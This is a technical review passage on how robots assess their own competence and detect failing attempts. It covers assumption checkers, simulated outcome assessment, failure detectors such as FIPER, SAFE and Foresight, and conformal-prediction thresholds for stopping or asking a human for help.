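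The method worked less well when a fault was outside the robot's experience. In another simulation, the researchers damaged the robot's motors so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected a violation, but the robot kept predicting success for a long time. Its training attempts had included drift of up to 2 units, and the drift in this test was 4.5. In the original maze system, the checkers returned only true or false. A checker like that can give the same answer for slight and severe drift, so the robot would compare itself with attempts that had gone reasonably well.

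A checker can also fail. In one test with the physical arm, a person moved each block away as the gripper reached for it. The checker for moving objects didn't work as designed, so the forecast based on assumption checkers stayed high. Adding the progress checkers brought it down within 30 to 40 seconds. Some assumptions had no checker, including the position of the maze robot's camera and the calibration of the arm's camera, because both were hard to test. A camera knocked out of place in the field could go unnoticed until it affected something else.

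These checkers take work to write. The maze robot's self-assessment needed more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's own software. Gautam and colleagues found that a subset of checkers could be enough, and that the sensor checkers discriminated well for relatively little effort. But their simulations varied the camera as well as the wheels, which gave those checkers something to detect. On a wet floor with a clear camera image, the sensor checkers might find no problem.

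### Predicting whether the forecast is right

The robot with damaged motors needed some way to tell that its past attempts were a poor guide. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich propose one in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. A forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, and any other as a prediction of failure. A second model then estimates the probability that this prediction is right, using four inputs:

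- the average distance between the current checker values and the nearest past cases
- the probability that the forecast gives to the predicted outcome
- the time used so far, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task already completed

The second model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it learns from additional data with known outcomes. The results were as follows:

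| Method | What it predicts | Maze AUROC | Maze ECE | Arm AUROC | Arm ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | Task success | 0.916 | 0.092 | 0.774 | 0.244 |
| With Platt scaling | Task success | 0.911 | 0.007 | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| With extra training data | Task success | 0.985 | 0.039 | 0.886 | 0.171 |
| Meta-assessment | Whether the forecast is right | 0.939 | 0.007 | 0.948 | 0.026 |

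Meta-assessment was about as well calibrated as Platt scaling. The figures 0.774 and 0.948 for the arm measure different things, although the paper cites the rise between them as evidence that meta-assessment discriminates better. The 0.774 is for ranking successful attempts above failed ones, and the 0.948 is for ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Converting the second model's output into a probability of success would make the two comparable. For example, if the forecast predicts failure and has a 90% chance of being right, the probability of success is 10%. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for this converted number.

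In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the second model used only the probability from the original forecast. Its AUROC for spotting wrong predictions was 0.567 in the maze and 0.574 on the arm, barely above chance. With all four inputs, the AUROC rose to 0.939 and 0.948, so the other inputs help a supervisor decide which forecasts to trust.

Distance from past cases accounts for a small part of that gain. Adding it to the other three inputs raised AUROC from 0.913 to 0.939 in the maze and from 0.912 to 0.948 on the arm. ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.007 in the maze but worsened from 0.016 to 0.026 on the arm.

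These tests don't show whether distance would reveal a new kind of fault, because all the data from the arm came from normal operation or camera faults. The distance also depends on the checkers, so if severe drift produces the same checker values as slight drift, the robot will still appear close to its past cases. The samples were moments within attempts, and the paper doesn't specify whether moments from one attempt could be in both the training and test sets. If they could, the test was easier than predicting a new attempt.

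### Simulating the task in advance

A robot with a motion model can also estimate its chances by simulating the task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes this in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which divides a robot's competence into five factors: how well its goals match what the user wants, how accurate its model of the world is, how good its planner is, what outcomes it expects, and how it has done before. The reasoning comes from engineering, where confidence in a design rises with the safety margin and falls with uncertainty. The paper shows how to calculate two of the factors, planner quality and expected outcomes.

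The calculation for expected outcomes is called outcome assessment. The user sets a requirement, such as arriving within 60 seconds, and the robot simulates the task many times with its own model. It then compares how far the good runs beat the requirement with how far the bad runs miss it. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, define two sums:

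*U* = Σ (margin + 1) × probability, over runs that meet the requirement

*L* = Σ shortfall × probability, over runs that miss it

The paper gives the score as 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*L*)), which can't fall below 0.5 because neither sum is negative. The robot's reported scores do fall close to 0, so the calculation presumably uses the logarithm of *U*/*L*. The score then simplifies to *U* / (*U* + *L*).

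Suppose that in 80% of simulated runs the robot arrives in 50 seconds, 10 seconds early, and in the other 20% it takes 90 seconds. Then *U* is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, *L* is 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the score is 0.59. On Conlon and colleagues' scale, this is "fair" confidence. If the late runs took only 65 seconds, *L* would be 1 and the score would be 0.90, or "very good", although the probability of arriving on time would still be 80%. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and checking its calibration as if it were one would give misleading results. It would be simpler to have the robot also report the share of simulated runs that met the requirement.

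### Simulating again after a surprise

Event-triggered reassessment (ET-GOA) keeps a robot's estimate current by repeating the simulations only when the robot's observations depart from its predictions, because repeating them continuously takes too much computing. It detects these departures with the surprise index, which is the probability of an observation less likely than the one the robot made.

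Suppose the model predicts that after 10 seconds the robot will be 4 metres down the hallway, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the robot is at 3.5 metres, the index is 0.32. At 3 metres it is 0.046, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position. When the robot tracks several quantities, it uses the lowest index among them.

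*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* tested this on a simulated delivery task. The robot chose one of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid with craters, which could disable it, and dust, which made its movements less predictable. It attempted 100 deliveries in each condition, comparing the craters and dust it could see with those on its map. When the craters and dust stayed in place, reassessment did no better than a single assessment at the start. When they moved after 10 steps, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than robots that assessed only once or chose destinations at random. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

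Conlon and colleagues later tried the method on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a 4-by-10-metre laboratory area. They ran 20 attempts in each of three conditions and averaged the lowest surprise index over each attempt. A value near 1 means the robot's observations matched its predictions.

| Condition | In simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough patch, included in the robot's model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
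| Rough patch, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The physical robot's index fell when it should have, but by less than in simulation. The rough patch was sandbags on the real floor and random disturbances in the simulator, so the two were not equally severe. The physical robot also had external cameras tracking its position and printed tags identifying the obstacles, neither of which it would have in an unfamiliar building.

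In simulation, checking the index took 0.003 seconds and a triggered reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The task had a 60-second driving limit, which didn't include assessment time. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which took more computing but brought the scores closer to those the robot would have got by reassessing at every step. The experiment tested whether the scores were up to date, but it didn't compare them with how often the robot succeeded.

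Ten demonstrations show how a human supervisor might use the method. One author supervised the Jackal, and a box appeared in its path. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and reached its goal.

### When the model itself is wrong

A simulated forecast can only be as accurate as the model behind it. Suppose the robot with the glass assumes a dry floor, where it succeeds in 90% of attempts, but the floor is wet. Simulating 100 deliveries gives an estimate near 90%, and simulating 10,000 makes that estimate more precise, but neither accounts for the wet floor.

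Event-triggered reassessment doesn't necessarily fix this. The robot slips, the surprise index falls, and the robot repeats its simulations from its new position. If the floor ahead is still dry in its model, the new estimate is again about 90%. In the earlier example, the correct estimate after a slip was about 46%. To reach it, the robot has to update the friction in its model as well as its position.

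The delivery experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the robot's model used the same rules of movement as the simulated world. The model could be wrong only about the obstacles, and the robot's sensors could correct those errors. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that a laser scanner may not distinguish a concrete block from a cardboard box of the same size, although the box is easier to drive over. They suggest that a human supervisor could supply the information the sensors miss.

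Assumption-alignment tracking is less affected by errors in the motion model because it learns η from the results of past attempts. If the planner's predictions are always 20% too optimistic, η will correct for that. But the correction reflects the conditions in those attempts, as the robot with damaged motors showed.

### How people used the reports

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* tested outcome assessment with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Hitting a crater ended the task. When a task included a calculated report, the robot first ran 100 simulations and then displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

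The researchers randomly assigned each participant either calculated reports or random ones, and either a robot that drove well or one that made half its moves at random. All participants also did some tasks without reports.

Fewer tasks failed when people saw the robot's calculated reports. But people also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, perhaps because they took low confidence as a sign that the task was hard. Some of the avoided failures may therefore be tasks that people abandoned, which is still a good result if losing the robot is costly.

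The reports had little effect on trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation.

People took more control after low-confidence reports, even though each manual move reduced their bonus. They also tended to follow reports whether or not the reports were accurate, so a robot that overstates its ability could lead people to leave it in control when they should take over.

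Even the calculated reports could have been wrong for the robot that drove badly. As the paper describes them, the simulations used the good driving policy for every robot, including the one that made half its moves at random. If so, that robot's reports would have described a better driver than it was.

The robot reported its confidence only once, at the start. Such a report becomes outdated during longer tasks, so the same researchers developed event-triggered reassessment.

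### Asking about an unfamiliar room

A robot can also admit that it doesn't know a place and ask someone. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, describe a robot that compares its camera image with places it has already seen. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the robot measures the distance *D* to the most similar known place. The probability that the current place is known is

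P(known) = exp(−*D*² / *S*²),

where the researchers set *S* using a large collection of photographs of places. At the average distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour, P(known) is 50%. At half that distance it is 84%, and at twice that distance it is 6%.

If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. Otherwise it uses the answer stored for the most similar place. A person can also give the robot general statements in advance, such as "you are not competent in nature". The robot then combines visual similarity with similarity in meaning, so a park counts as partly natural.

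Burghouts and colleagues illustrate the method with images that a robot recorded in an office building, where the task was to find people. In the first corridor, the robot asked for feedback, and a person answered that it was competent because it could detect people standing in the open. It applied that answer to other corridors without asking again. In a laboratory room, it asked again and learned that it was not competent, because desks and chairs hid the people sitting there. On a second trip along the same route, it recognised both kinds of place and needed no help. The paper gives no error rates, so the example doesn't show how often the method would be right.

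The person's answer adds information that the robot's model lacks. But the robot uses only appearance to decide when to ask, so it wouldn't ask about a wet corridor that looks like a familiar dry one.

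## Detecting a failing attempt in time to stop it

A failure detector watches an attempt and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can use evidence that appears only after the attempt starts. If a wet corridor looks dry, for example, the robot has no reason to lower its forecast until it first slips. A detector can also catch failures that are due to chance. If a grasp works nine times in ten, even a perfect forecast is 90% every time, but once the gripper has closed, a detector can check whether it is holding the object.

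A useful detector catches most failures early enough to stop the attempt and raises few false alarms, since each one interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. A detector that registers a dropped glass only when it hits the floor is accurate but too late to help. These aims conflict. Raising an alarm at the first step of every attempt would catch every failure as early as possible, but it would also stop every attempt that would have succeeded.

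### Unfamiliar scenes and erratic plans

Some detectors learn only from successful attempts, so developers don't have to risk damage by causing failures to train them. FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and its best-performing scores measure how far the controller's current input departs from those in successful attempts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signal with its detector, FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also erratic.

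FIPER uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. One has random parameters that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs for scenes from successful attempts. Their outputs nearly match on a familiar scene and usually differ on an unfamiliar one, so FIPER uses the distance between the outputs as its score. VLAConf's random labels rely on a similar idea.

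To measure how erratic the plans are, FIPER has the controller generate several plans for the same moment. The variance between plans would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans that both work. FIPER instead divides the space into cells and counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell at each future step. It then calculates the entropy,

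−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of plans in a cell, and adds up the results over the planned steps. If four of eight plans go left and four go right, the entropy at that step is 1 bit. If all eight are in different cells, it is 3 bits. FIPER also sums each signal over a short window of recent moments, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target. For each physical task, FIPER learned from 10 successful attempts and was tested on 20 others in changed conditions. The rope was placed in new positions with a twist that altered how it bent, and the chair started in new poses. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of failures detected and the percentage of successes not flagged, was 85% for the rope and 96% for the chair.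 Half of the rope attempts succeeded, so misjudging one more attempt would lower the rope result by five percentage points. Balanced accuracy on the simulated tasks was 66% to 73%. Across all five tasks, FIPER averaged 78% and FAIL-Detect's main score averaged 69%.

The results for different alarm rules, averaged over the five tasks, show how the aims conflict. The last column gives the share of the time limit that had passed when the detector caught a failure.

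| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, loose threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal, strict threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either signal, loose threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Römer and colleagues use the second rule for their main results. They chose the threshold type and window length that scored best across the test tasks, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

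How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the robot with the glass succeeds in 90 of 100 deliveries. The first rule would give a supervisor about 22 alarms, 7 of them real, and the second would give about 41, 9 of them real. If the robot succeeded in only 40 of 100 deliveries in a new building, the second rule would give about 69 alarms, 55 of them real. This assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same in the new building, which they may not. The researchers set the strict threshold to interrupt between 1% and 10% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 16%. Most of the test attempts took place in changed conditions, which the method for setting the threshold doesn't cover.

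### A classifier on the controller's activations

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on failures as well as successes. Just before a VLA computes a movement, its last layer holds activations, a long list of numbers that summarises the images and the instruction. SAFE passes these to a small network that outputs a failure score. Each training attempt needs only a label for its final outcome, because training raises the score at every step of a failed attempt and lowers it at every step of a successful one.

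The idea came from a plot of one VLA's activations. During failures at different tasks, they fell in the same region, which suggested that a single detector could work for tasks it had never seen. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on seven of LIBERO's ten long simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, using three VLAs. In a second simulator, they trained it on three tasks and tested it on a fourth. AUROC here is based on each attempt's peak score:

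| Method | AUROC, training tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up a score for each step | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, with a network that has memory | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to past attempts, best version | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| FAIL-Detect's main score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Action probabilities, best version | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The first version of SAFE adds a positive amount to its score at every step, so the score grows with the length of the attempt. Römer and colleagues found that running totals detect failures late, and mainly because failed attempts last longer. The version of SAFE with memory doesn't keep a running total and did almost as well, so length probably doesn't explain the whole result.

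Gu and colleagues also collected 780 attempts on a physical Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and held out three tasks. The first version of SAFE ranked attempts best, and the second did about as well as a simple distance measure. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision. FIPER needs several plans each time, which is slower with a large model. Gu and colleagues found that generating ten plans took 1.5 times as long as generating one for the VLA π0, and 2.2 times as long for π0-FAST, a variant that outputs action tokens.

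A failure detector with a high AUROC isn't necessarily usable as an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's simulated camera image, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise the moments just before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.97, although the training and test attempts shared tasks and starting positions. Even when they set the threshold so that only the top 5% of scores from attempts with normal images would trigger a warning, the classifier raised 3.3 separate warnings per normal-image attempt. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, AUROC fell to 0.69.

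A detector gives many warnings because it makes a new decision at every step. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of successful attempts would have at least one. A threshold therefore has to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole attempt.

### Predictions from a world model

In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, to interpret camera images in light of what the robot is doing. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, but after a command to lift, it suggests that the gripper missed.

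Each time the controller produces a plan, Foresight's world model takes the latest camera images and the planned movements and predicts the result, as a list of numbers rather than a picture. A second network, which like SAFE learns from attempts labelled as successes or failures, processes all the predictions so far and outputs a failure score. Each new prediction starts from the latest camera images, so the second network can learn which sequences of predictions end in failure, although Foresight doesn't directly calculate the gap between the predicted and actual scenes. The method works without access to the controller's activations.

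The physical tests used 120 attempts for each of three controllers on a small ReactorX arm, and 44 attempts for a fourth on a Franka arm. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.5 (Franka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| SAFE, adding up a score for each step | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
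| Random-network score, similar to FIPER's first signal | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Foresight | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Foresight has the best score in three columns, but the samples are small. Each test split for π0.5 had about eight successes, and one of SAFE's scores for that controller varied by ±0.36 between splits.

Foresight was tested only on tasks it had trained on, so some of its apparent skill could come from having learned which tasks are hard. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, Foresight scored 0.89 and SAFE 0.91. But the controller's success rate ranged from 2% to 100% across those tasks, and ranking attempts only by their task's success rate would score 0.86. On the physical arm with ACT, the same ranking would score about 0.71. This ranking can't work on BEHAVIOR-1K, because the researchers collected 50 successes and 50 failures for each of four long household tasks in simulation.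 Foresight scored 0.76 there, SAFE 0.72 and FAIL-Detect 0.54.

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on new controllers, but not on new tasks. A detector trained on π0.5's attempts scored 0.94 on ACT's, while one trained on ACT's scored only 0.56 on π0.5's. They suggest this is because π0.5 often recovers from mistakes. After missing one toy, it may pick up another and come back for the first, whereas ACT tends to fail after a miss. A detector trained only on ACT's attempts could therefore mistake a recovery for a failure.

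Foresight takes about 183 milliseconds to compute each score on a data-centre graphics processor. The wait between scores can be longer, since all three methods update their score only when the controller makes a new plan. In the physical tests, ACT carried out 100 commands between plans. At 20 commands a second, a robot that dropped a glass just after starting a plan could continue for five seconds before the detector updated its score.

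### Detectors in changed conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAFE works under conditions that differ from its training, and tried to make it more robust. They changed the scene or wording of familiar tasks without changing the goal, such as by putting a soft toy beside the cube or replacing "pick up" with "grab". They then had the controller attempt each altered task, and added the outcomes to both the detector's training data and the data used to set its threshold.

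The physical tests, on a Franka arm, included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and new starting positions. The researchers report F1, which is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *R* is the share of failures caught and *P* is the share of alarms that are real. The figures are averages over nine threshold settings:

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
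|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

In both physical tests, SAFE had a lower F1 score than a detector that always raises an alarm. F1 gives no credit for raising no alarm during a successful attempt, so a constant alarm scores well without being useful. Still, SAFE's F1 in the physical test with π0 was only 0.17 at the setting meant to allow false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, so it must have missed roughly three-quarters of the failures or more.

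SAFECAST did better in all four tests, though it was still below the constant alarm for the physical π0. It also had more training data (76 physical attempts for π0, compared with SAFE's 44), so some of the gain may come from quantity rather than contrast. Adding more variety, through changes in lighting, table colour and grammar, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple rewordings. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that detection may still get worse under changes missing from the training data.

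This table shows which changes the three families have faced:

| Condition | FIPER | SAFE and SAFECAST | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object | Yes, but only altered sizes and shapes: 66–73% balanced accuracy in simulation | Yes, mixed with other changes: physical F1 of 0.41 and 0.75 for SAFE, 0.54 and 0.81 for SAFECAST | Not tested |
| New instruction | Not tested, because each controller knew one task | Yes: SAFE's AUROC was 0.77–0.78 on new simulated tasks | Not tested |
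| New room | Not tested | Not tested, apart from new backgrounds, clutter and lighting | Not tested |
| Changed friction | Not tested; the closest case is the twisted rope, with 85% balanced accuracy | Not tested | Not tested |

Other researchers may have tested detectors in new rooms or on slippery floors, but these papers provide no evidence about either.

### Unusual is not the same as failing

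Gu and colleagues point out that a strange scene can be harmless, which is a problem for failure detectors as well as for familiarity scores such as VLAConf's. Römer and colleagues' own tests support this objection. After they changed the block sizes and target positions in a simulated sorting task, the controller still succeeded in 57% of attempts. Across the five tasks, one method that relied on unfamiliarity alone interrupted 76% of successful attempts.

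FIPER raises an alarm only when the robot's plans are erratic and the scene is unfamiliar. With the strict threshold, requiring both signals instead of either one cut the share of successful attempts that were interrupted from 82% to 16%, but raised the share of failures that were missed from 2% to 28%. Checking for erratic plans helps when an unfamiliar scene turns out to be harmless, but not when the robot is confidently wrong, such as when it carries on smoothly after missing a grasp.

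A detector trained on failures can recognise that kind of mistake. In two of Gu and colleagues' simulated examples, the controller missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement, and SAFE raised an alarm even though it hadn't been trained on those tasks. This answers the objection more directly, because the detector learns from examples of failure instead of inferring failure from unfamiliarity. But it depends on which failures the developers recorded. To detect a fall on a wet floor, SAFE or Foresight would probably need examples of slips, including some from which the robot recovered, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat every slip as a failure.

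## Setting the point at which the robot must stop or ask

A confidence estimate or failure score becomes useful once someone has chosen the value at which the robot stops or asks for help. The right value depends on how serious a failure would be and whether the estimate or score is still accurate where the robot works.

### The break-even point

Suppose a success is worth a gain *G*, a failure costs a loss *L*, and declining the task is worth nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth on average

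*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a spilled glass is as bad as a delivered one is good, the robot should attempt any delivery with a better than even chance of success. If a spill is 19 times as bad, that chance must be above 95%.

A robot that reports a 96% chance of success would exceed that threshold and expect to gain 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20 units per attempt. If its true chance is 70%, the result is 0.70 − 0.30 × 19 = −5.0, an average loss of five units per attempt. The harm from this 26-point error depends on how bad a spill is. If a spill lost only as much as a delivery gained, the threshold would be 50%, and the robot would still be right to make the attempt at 70%.

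The robot may also be able to ask a person for help. If help ensures success but reduces the gain by *c*, which is less than *G*, going ahead alone is better only when *p* is above 1 − *c*/(*L* + *G*). With a gain of 1, a loss of 19 and a reduction of 0.5 for help, the minimum *p* for going ahead alone rises from 95% to 97.5%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the same rule into a language model's test instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 95%, a mistake loses 19 points. But a model may not follow the bar it is given. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the developers of an earlier training method found that their model didn't learn to behave differently at different bars.

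The break-even rule needs a true probability, but many of the scores that robots produce aren't probabilities. Conformal prediction works with scores on any scale, because it uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate at a chosen level.

### A threshold from past attempts

In the version called split conformal prediction, a developer first finishes training the failure detector, then collects *n* successful attempts that played no part in the training. Each attempt gets one score, such as the highest failure score it reached at any step. Using one score per attempt means that the error rate applies to whole attempts, not to single steps. The developer picks an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the score in position

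*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In later attempts, the robot raises an alarm when its score goes above the threshold.

With 200 successful attempts and α = 0.1, (*n* + 1)(1 − α) is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could be swapped without changing their joint probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the proof. If the score of a new successful attempt and the 200 old scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to rank in any of the 201 positions. It is at or below the 181st smallest old score exactly when it is among the 181 lowest of the 201, which has a probability of 181/201, or 90.05%. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 20/201, or 9.95%.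 For any *n*, the chance of no alarm is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how *k* was chosen.

The method needs at least 9 successes to set a useful threshold for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and at least 99 for a rate of 1%. With only 8 successes and a 10% rate, *k* is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only safe threshold is infinity and the alarm never sounds.

### What the guarantee covers

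The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 200 successes the developer might have collected. For a particular set, the rate on later successes will usually be between about 6% and 14%.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because the calculation used no failures. If the detector's scores were random numbers, the method would still hold false alarms to 10%, but the detector would catch only 10% of failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) has a similar gap, because it calibrates its detector for unfamiliar situations without any examples of them. Its guarantee limits how often the detector flags a familiar situation, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

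To limit missed failures, a developer can apply the method to past failures instead. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for driver warnings and robotic grasping. If a developer has 30 past failures, the robot can raise an alarm whenever its score reaches the lowest of their scores. It then misses a new failure only if that failure scores below all 30, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. With fewer past failures, keeping the same miss rate leads to more false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the order of the scores, with *T* past failures and a permitted miss rate of ε, must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε. With nine past failures and a permitted miss rate of 5%, at least half of all successful attempts would trigger an alarm.

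Thirty failures at 19 units each cost 570 units, so a developer may prefer to collect them with plastic cups, but those failures may not be exchangeable with failures involving full glasses. Luo and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to each failure separately. That may be enough for someone with one robot, but an operator with a large fleet could see many missed failures at once if they share a cause.

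The guarantee also doesn't hold for each room separately. If five rooms produce equal numbers of successes, the false-alarm rate could be 2.5% in four of them and 40% in the fifth, and the average would still be 10%. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can guarantee its error rate in every possible situation without further assumptions. If there are only a few rooms and the developer knows them in advance, they can set a threshold for each, but they would have to collect a separate set of attempts in each room.

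Finally, a limit on false alarms doesn't show whether the robot's chance of success is above the break-even point. Suppose a detector interrupts 10% of the deliveries that would succeed and 70% of those that would fail. In a building where the robot would succeed in 90 of 100 deliveries, 81 successes and 3 failures go uninterrupted, a success rate of 96%. In a building where it would succeed in only 40 of 100, 36 successes and 18 failures go uninterrupted, a rate of 67%. If the break-even point is 95%, the robot should carry on when there is no alarm in the first building but not in the second, although the detector's error rates are the same in both.

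### A planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Its method, KnowNo, decides when the robot should ask a person which action to take. For example, the robot might ask which bowl to use if someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

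The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software records the probability the model gives to each letter. To calibrate, the researchers collect scenarios with known right answers. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the conformal rule picks a threshold *q* from these scores. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. It carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

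For instance, suppose *q* is 0.75, so an option needs at least 25% to remain. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 80% and 15%, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead with it.

With a target of 85%, the right option remains in at least 85% of new scenarios on average. Ren and colleagues also wanted the target to hold for their particular calibration set with 99% probability. With 400 calibration scenarios, this requires calibrating for about 89%.

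A task with several steps needs another adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Whole tasks can be exchangeable, so KnowNo scores each task by the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer at any step. If that probability passes the threshold, the right answer remains at every step, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time.

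In two tests on physical robots, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities sum to a set total. They tuned that total in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of attempts |
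| Sorting toy food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the simpler rule, but it still asked for help in nearly every attempt at sorting the food. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, which only leads to more questions. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the right plan still remained among the options often enough to meet the target, but the help rate rose to 86%.

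In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases and completed the task in 76%. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the plan. Ren and colleagues state that it assumes the robot can carry out any plan the planner proposes, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and people answer faithfully. The first assumption may fail on an unfamiliar floor, and KnowNo gives the robot no option to report that it understands the request but can't carry it out.

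### Unclear instructions and missing skills

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds that option. The robot's learned controller generates ten candidate plans for the same scene, and a world model predicts the result of each, as in Foresight. A vision-language model describes each result in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A second vision-language model then compares these descriptions, and the option "none of the above", with the instruction.

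Conformal prediction determines which options remain, and the robot does one of three things:

- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person wants the left hole or the right.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and the corrections become training data.

Asking a question costs much less than having someone steer the arm, so the distinction saves effort as well as preventing failures.

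Vision-language models tend to give too much probability to one reading of an instruction. The software therefore first prompts the model to list the possible meanings and how likely each one is, then rates the options under each meaning and combines the results. Suppose someone asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten plans use the right-hand hole. The model strongly favours that hole when asked directly, but listing the meanings first adds the possibility that the person is left-handed, which moves some probability to "none of the above".

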